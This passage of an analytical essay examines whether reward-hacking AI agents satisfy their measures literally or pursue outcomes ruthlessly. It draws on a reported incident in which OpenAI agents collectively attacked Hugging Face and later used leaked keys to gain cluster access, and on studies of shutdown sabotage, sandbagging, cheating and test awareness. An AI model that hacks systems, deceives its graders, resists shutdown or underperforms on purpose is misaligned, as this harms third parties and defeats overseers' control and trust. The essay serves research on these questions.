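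Training is another possible source. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that most of the incident looks like reward hacking taken too far, but that reward hacking can't explain why an agent would give up its own score. One proposed explanation is that OpenAI trained agents in groups, and Patel suggested that they might have shared a reward. An agent trained that way would still be pursuing its measure when it gave up its own score, because the measure would be the group's score. One commenter doubted this because companies usually reward a model for its own answer.

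Cotra reports that OpenAI has said it trained its agents to collaborate through an approved tool. This doesn't establish that the agents shared a reward. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. One agent that volunteered told itself, "We should obey collective."

Another suggestion is that each agent reasoned that copies of itself would make the same choice, which would make cooperation rational. *Liquid intelligence* argues that this is possible but poorly supported, because experiments in which models play cooperation games with themselves don't bear it out, though it says the results are complicated.

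### Competing interpretations

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that, compared with incidents six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her impression of how far the agents' motives and abilities had moved towards that point, and doesn't mean that a takeover is more likely than not. Her reasons were that the agents took on projects that might have needed weeks to succeed, gathered resources without a specific use in mind, and made sacrifices that let the group achieve things a single agent couldn't.

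The most reassuring finding is that the agents gave so little thought to people, but Cotra doubts that this would hold in other circumstances. The agents seem to have based their plans on what they read about how the scorer worked. She thinks that if they had read that humans would check the transcripts, as METR's staff do in its own evaluations, they would probably have worked just as hard to fool the humans. Nobody has tested this prediction, but if it is right, an agent that pursues only a passing score could still set out to deceive its overseers.

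Contraptions' *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security experts who see a much more ordinary failure involving badly isolated software, exposed login details and an irresponsible test. David Rein, a METR researcher who wasn't part of the investigation, leaned towards the first view and called the agents a "complex mini-society". The security failures were real and explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but they don't explain why the agents tried to.

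OpenAI's explanations focus on training pressures. In *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, Eastland quotes Michael Dalton of OpenAI as saying that leading models "really like to cheat" because training often pushes them to work fast. That may explain why the agents started looking for shortcuts, but they then spent days on projects far slower than submitting the flag they already had. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

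TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports OpenAI's finding that the board made some agents more willing to take risks. One agent remarked that they had "diverged" from the original task. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise argues that being in a group made the agents' individual failings worse. If so, the behaviour of 700 agents isn't 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model's goals, because most of them joined an attack that was already under way.

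Patel wondered whether the hacking tasks had also made the agents more inclined to commit crimes. Cotra thought the impossible tasks mattered more, because OpenAI had described an agent that broke out of its test environment and cheated on a biology task when a tool it needed was missing.

Redwood Research argues that this sort of coordination is dangerous even if models remain mostly short-sighted, because the models could leave a lasting foothold inside an AI company. Something similar soon happened at OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in a separate evaluation found access keys that the first group had left in a shared store, and used them to gain administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. The keys were useful to these agents whether or not the first group had planned it. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 19 July, which is how it discovered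 the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident, even for its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't change the task and see whether the agents behaved differently. They had to infer motives from what the agents did and wrote, and a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its reasons.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In the case of the malicious code with the harmless-sounding description, its summary didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators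 saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. These problems cast the most doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a biased or careless reader would miss such attempts.

The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. So the investigators couldn't say whether training had rewarded the agents for helping one another, which matters a great deal for interpreting the sacrifices.

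The sudden stop on 12 July probably kept most of the leading agents from submitting an answer, so nobody knows which cheat they would have settled on, or whether they would have stopped once they were confident of passing.

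## Which observations would tell the two readings apart?

Cheating is evidence of ruthlessness only if a ruthless agent is more likely to cheat than a literal one. Suppose a coding agent faces a hard task and would cheat with a probability of 0.9 on either reading. Someone who starts with even odds between the two and then sees it cheat should still have even odds, because

new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.9).

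Now suppose that the agent's score is secure and it still has time and tools left. The chance that it carries on, to protect the result or add to it, is 0.6 on the ruthless reading and 0.1 on the literal one. These numbers are all invented. If the odds start even and the agent carries on, they become 6 to 1 in favour of the ruthless reading, a probability of about 86%. If it stops, they become 4 to 9, or about 31%, whereas seeing more cheats would not have changed the odds.

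The calculation leaves out agents that have neither motive. An agent that is bad at noticing when it has finished might carry on half the time. If all three explanations start out equally likely, seeing the agent carry on raises the probability of ruthlessness only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5), or 50%. A good test therefore has to rule out confusion and habit as well as literal-mindedness.

| Test | Literal agent | Ruthless agent | What else could look ruthless |
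|---|---|---|---|
| Let it continue once its score is secure | Stops | Guards or enlarges the result | Not noticing that it has finished |
| Raise the price of the shortcut | Switches to whatever now passes most cheaply | Pays more if the shortcut is still the surest way | Misjudging the price |
| Forbid the shortcut plainly | Obeys if it expects someone to check | Obeys only if disobeying would endanger the result | Misunderstanding the rule |
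| Remove the measure | Has nothing left to satisfy | Pursues the same outcome | Assuming that there is a hidden grader |
| Offer useful resources that the task doesn't need | Ignores them | Takes them | Misjudging what the task needs |
| See whom it deceives | Whoever or whatever decides the score | Also people who might interfere later | A person's opinion being part of the score |
| Move it to a new setting | Meets whatever someone checks there | Carries its aim across | A habit or character learned in training |

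### Tests that researchers have tried

No published experiment seems to have guaranteed an agent's score and then observed what it did next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closest. In its experiment, models played ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and could cheat by finding a hidden solution. They often played several games before cheating, but once GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This result doesn't tell the two readings apart, because each new game brought a new score to win.

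A model can also keep going out of inertia. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small language models often kept querying a source after judging its results useless. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that it could answer from its own knowledge made almost no difference. It began to give up in response to the evidence only when the researchers disabled the failing tool after five useless results. This persistence isn't ruthless, so continuing after success is evidence of ruthlessness only if the extra work protects or enlarges the result.

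Researchers have varied what a model gives up to win honestly, though apparently not what it gives up by cheating. In one experiment, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played a large version of noughts and crosses against a very strong opponent. A win earned 10 points and a loss took away 1. The models could tamper with the game or spend points on a hint, which was an honest way to win. All three cheated more as hints required more points. They almost never bought a hint at 11 points, when winning with it would leave them no better off than losing.

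This is evidence against a fixed habit of cheating, but an agent that satisfies a measure literally also weighs the drawbacks of its options. A better test would block the small cheat and leave a drastic one available, such as attacking the scorer. The agent could then either switch to the drastic cheat or return to honest work.

Plain bans often stop models from cheating on programming tests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents would take shortcuts that gave them resources or kept them running. The instructions forbade these shortcuts in most conditions. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service within its budget and could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to finish an analysis before its machine shut down and could interfere with the shutdown controls. Across ten models, agents took the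 shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases.

When the researchers blocked the official route, leaving only the forbidden shortcut to complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points (33 more cases in 210 runs). Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. Both readings predict the rise, but in most of these runs agents still left the task unfinished. On either reading, an agent that cared only about the result should have taken the one route that worked. Some agents may have failed to find it, but many were probably obeying the rule.

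The resources in those tasks helped the agents finish, so a better test would offer resources they don't need. *SysAdmin* (2026) uses AI judges to look for actions that a task did not strictly require, including gathering resources, gaining autonomy and concealing things. But it is hard to decide what a task requires. An agent that copies a database before editing it may be hoarding data or just being careful, and the judges tended to flag too much. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a useful control in which the agent is allowed to take the shortcut but gains nothing by it. If the agent takes it anyway, it can't be doing so for the sake of the task.

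Nobody seems to have removed the measure altogether. The experiment on snapshots of o3 changed only what the model believed its grader wanted. Removing it would be difficult, because a model may still assume that someone will grade its work.

Evidence about whom agents deceive comes mainly from the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the deception was aimed at the scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether agents actively tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. A controlled experiment could set the same task twice, once with a program as the only judge and once with a colleague who could cancel the program's pass a week later. An agent trying to keep its pass would have a reason to mislead the colleague, whereas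 one trying only to record a pass would ignore them.

In new settings, cheating sometimes spread to unrelated harm and sometimes stopped when the conversation ended. A broader study by the UK AI Security Institute, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, describes more than 600,000 runs of 23 models in 11 settings, in which an agent could, for example, delete messages suggesting that people should restrict it. The researchers switched 12 features of the settings on and off at random. Six, such as a threat to the agent's continued operation, were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent with goals of its own. The other six included the date of the scenario and an instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of.

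Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. Giving an agent a goal, or a conflict with the people it worked for, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. Purely random misbehaviour wouldn't follow incentives like this. But UK AISI acknowledges the half-and-half split depends on which features it chose. It also can't tell whether a conflict gave agents a reason to delete messages or just drew their attention to the possibility.

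### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that language models would sabotage a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. The models fetched each problem by running a script. Partway through, a message warned them that fetching the next problem would shut down their machine. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the results for thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

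Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The result also doesn't tell the two readings apart, because literal and ruthless agents both have to keep the machine running until they have passed.

The models differed more once Palisade told them to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the prompt specified that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

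Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's, since the model failed if it did anything before requesting the next problem.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied immediately |
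|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and it should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it has been wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that a participant in a one-week project later checked this for o4-mini using Palisade's code. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with Google DeepMind's.

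The last row of the table is the most useful for choosing between the readings. An agent with a long-term aim would have a reason to keep running after submitting its answers, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all shut down every time. Literal satisfaction predicts this, but so does ruthlessness limited to the current task, because nothing in the experiment could undo the submission. If the models had known that somebody might reject their answers after the shutdown, the result would have been better evidence of whether they aimed to protect those answers.

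Thorstad treats the episode as weak evidence that future AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because it involved a single harmless task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions stopped the resistance in other models. These are fair objections to such a broad conclusion. But Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most, so its success with three other models doesn't show that the same wording would have worked on Grok 4.

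Some readers thought that Google DeepMind had answered the wrong question. One commenter argued that a model which sabotages a shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning as theories of instrumental convergence predict. The commenter added that clear instructions override that reasoning for now, but nobody can write a prompt that rules out every harmful means in advance. One of the investigators replied that trying to stay on to finish the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the first was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no real difference, since a model that reasoned further would conclude that staying on helps with nearly every task.

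They disagreed more about what the results implied for later models than about what the models had done. One of Palisade's researchers has since said that the team never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that both sides attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task. The result is still worrying, because models tampered with a safety mechanism to finish some maths problems when the instructions didn't say whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown took priority.

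The same researcher pointed out that, with enough attempts, somebody can find a prompt that removes almost any bad behaviour, and probably one that produces it too. How hard the researchers had to search is therefore part of the evidence. Palisade found the shutdown result on roughly its second attempt, which makes it harder to dismiss as a fluke.

### What a chain of thought can show

A model's reasoning often shows how it understood its task. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (March 2026) describes a test involving deliberate underperformance. In the test, DeepSeek's R1 learned that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not release it and would remove some of its abilities. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

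Although this looked like self-preservation, R1's chain of thought repeatedly referred to a sentence in the prompt about determining whether the model could be deployed, and included the conclusion that the user wanted it to do badly. When the researchers made the user's wishes clearer, underperformance fell to about 4% in R1, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes, and from 31.6% to zero in o3. They later said their conclusion was too strong for o3, because they couldn't see its full reasoning.

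The hypothesis here came from the chain of thought, and changing the prompt tested it. *Why did my model do that?* recommends working in this order because a model's stated reasons can hide what is driving its behaviour. In one experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's funding pitch and discovered that the main client was using the company's product to watch an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling details cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics wasn't the reason the model gave most often.

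Changing one detail at a time can mislead too. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no visible effect until the researchers removed several other reasons for disclosure. The recipient also mattered. Kimi disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs but to a regulator in only 23%, which is hard to explain if it was acting purely on ethical grounds.

A model's account of its own behaviour can also depend on who seems to be responsible for it. Another experiment, described in *Why did my model do that?*, gave Kimi K2 Thinking a guessing game in which it could read the secret number from a file. When the researchers asked whether reading the file was legitimate, Kimi said yes 80% of the time if the question continued its own conversation, but never if it judged the same record from outside. The researchers call this rationalisation. One reader suggested that the model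 may have no fixed belief to hide, since different contexts produce different reasoning.

A chain of thought best distinguishes the two readings when it mentions something that only one of them requires. A plan to pass the tests fits both readings. A plan to stop a colleague from replacing the tests next week would be much better evidence of ruthlessness, especially if the plan changed in response to what the colleague did. The absence of such a plan is only weak evidence against ruthlessness, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

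### Looking for plans inside the network

Researchers can also look for planning in a model's internal activity. In networks trained to play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they have found representations of future moves, and altering these representations can change the moves the network makes. Similar evidence could have settled whether the network steering the racing boat was planning ahead to score points or just turning whenever the targets came into view.

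Evidence that the boat planned would not have shown whether it was ruthless, because a literal agent can plan too. Finding the easiest way to pass a test may take several steps. To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to find what the agent uses to score its plans, then check whether that score stops rising once the agent is sure to pass or keeps rising with every extra safeguard. Nobody seems to have done this in a large language model.

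Researchers can sometimes find an objective inside a language model, however. In one exercise, they trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model then did whatever it believed those programs would rate highly, including things that training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three worked it out, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. But the researchers had planted one clear objective, which may be easier to find than the mixture of drives that ordinary training produces.

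### When the agent suspects a test

A model that recognises a test can look either better or worse than it is. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. That rose to 89% of the failures when the instructions had told it in advance to allow a shutdown. If it treated getting round the shutdown as the real challenge, its sabotage is weak evidence of what it would do on a real machine.

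The opposite error is more dangerous. Return to the agent with a secure score, and suppose that a ruthless one recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves just like a literal one. Its chance of carrying on falls to

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Seeing the agent carry on now raises even odds of ruthless pursuit only to 2 to 1, and seeing it stop lowers them only to 8 to 9, which is hardly reassuring. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because the agent will probably recognise it again.

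*Why did my model do that?* separates two kinds of awareness. A model may notice that a situation feels artificial, or it may also work out what the researchers are measuring. Only the second lets it change its behaviour to game the test. Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the funding pitch looked like a test, but it disclosed the surveillance about as often in those runs as in the others. This is some evidence that Kimi wasn't gaming the test, though the comparison would miss any suspicions Kimi didn't state.

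More realistic tests reduce the problem. The guessing game was unrealistic because no sensible designer would leave the secret number's location in the game's code, and a model might take it as an invitation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead used ordinary documents, logs and deadlines, and left threats to replace the model out of their basic version. However, models misbehave less often in realistic settings, so researchers need many more runs to learn anything.

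### What would count against Turner and Byrnes

Turner has said what would prove him wrong about reward. A credible published result would have to give a system trained by reinforcement learning a clear choice between raising its reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without raising the signal. The system would have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task would not count.

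The behaviour must also come from ordinary training, not from instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. Because a model might seek reward only after reading that clever AIs do, Turner made a second prediction with stricter conditions for failure. It fails only if the behaviour appears in a model that has never read about AI, if it persists after such stereotypes are removed, or if a credible analysis traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

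These criteria are clear enough to test, which is rare in this debate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't meet them. Many tried to tamper with the scorer, but nobody gave them the choice that Turner describes, and the circumstances of their training are not public. His criteria also concern only reward. An agent that would do anything to make the tests pass, but did not pursue its reward signal, would be ruthless without contradicting his prediction.

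Byrnes has been less definite. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked whether he would change his mind if models were still not psychopathic once reinforcement learning dominated their training. He gave three cases and said how confused each would make him:

- He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from random weights using only automatic checks, and got one that wasn't psychopathic.
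- He would "probably" be confused if a company did so much of this training that the chain of thought was no longer recognisable as any language, and the model still wasn't psychopathic.
- He would "maybe" be confused if such training produced results that the original model had almost no chance of reaching, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, however cleverly researchers sampled from it.

He points out that confusion is weaker than a change of mind, because he might find a way to explain the result. He adds that he could probably make a stronger prediction if he spent more time on it.

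The first case would be hard to arrange, since a model with random weights would almost never pass a check and so have nothing to learn from. In the second, researchers could no longer use the chain of thought to judge whether the model was ruthless. They would have to rely on its behaviour, and the model might recognise their tests.

People could also disagree about what "not psychopathic" means, as they could about the racing boat. If training from random weights produced a capable agent that gamed its checks and then stopped, he could cite the gaming as evidence for his view, while his critics could cite the fact that it stopped. The agent's behaviour would settle the disagreement only if the agent understood that people could take away its result, had a realistic way to prevent them, and believed that nobody was testing it.
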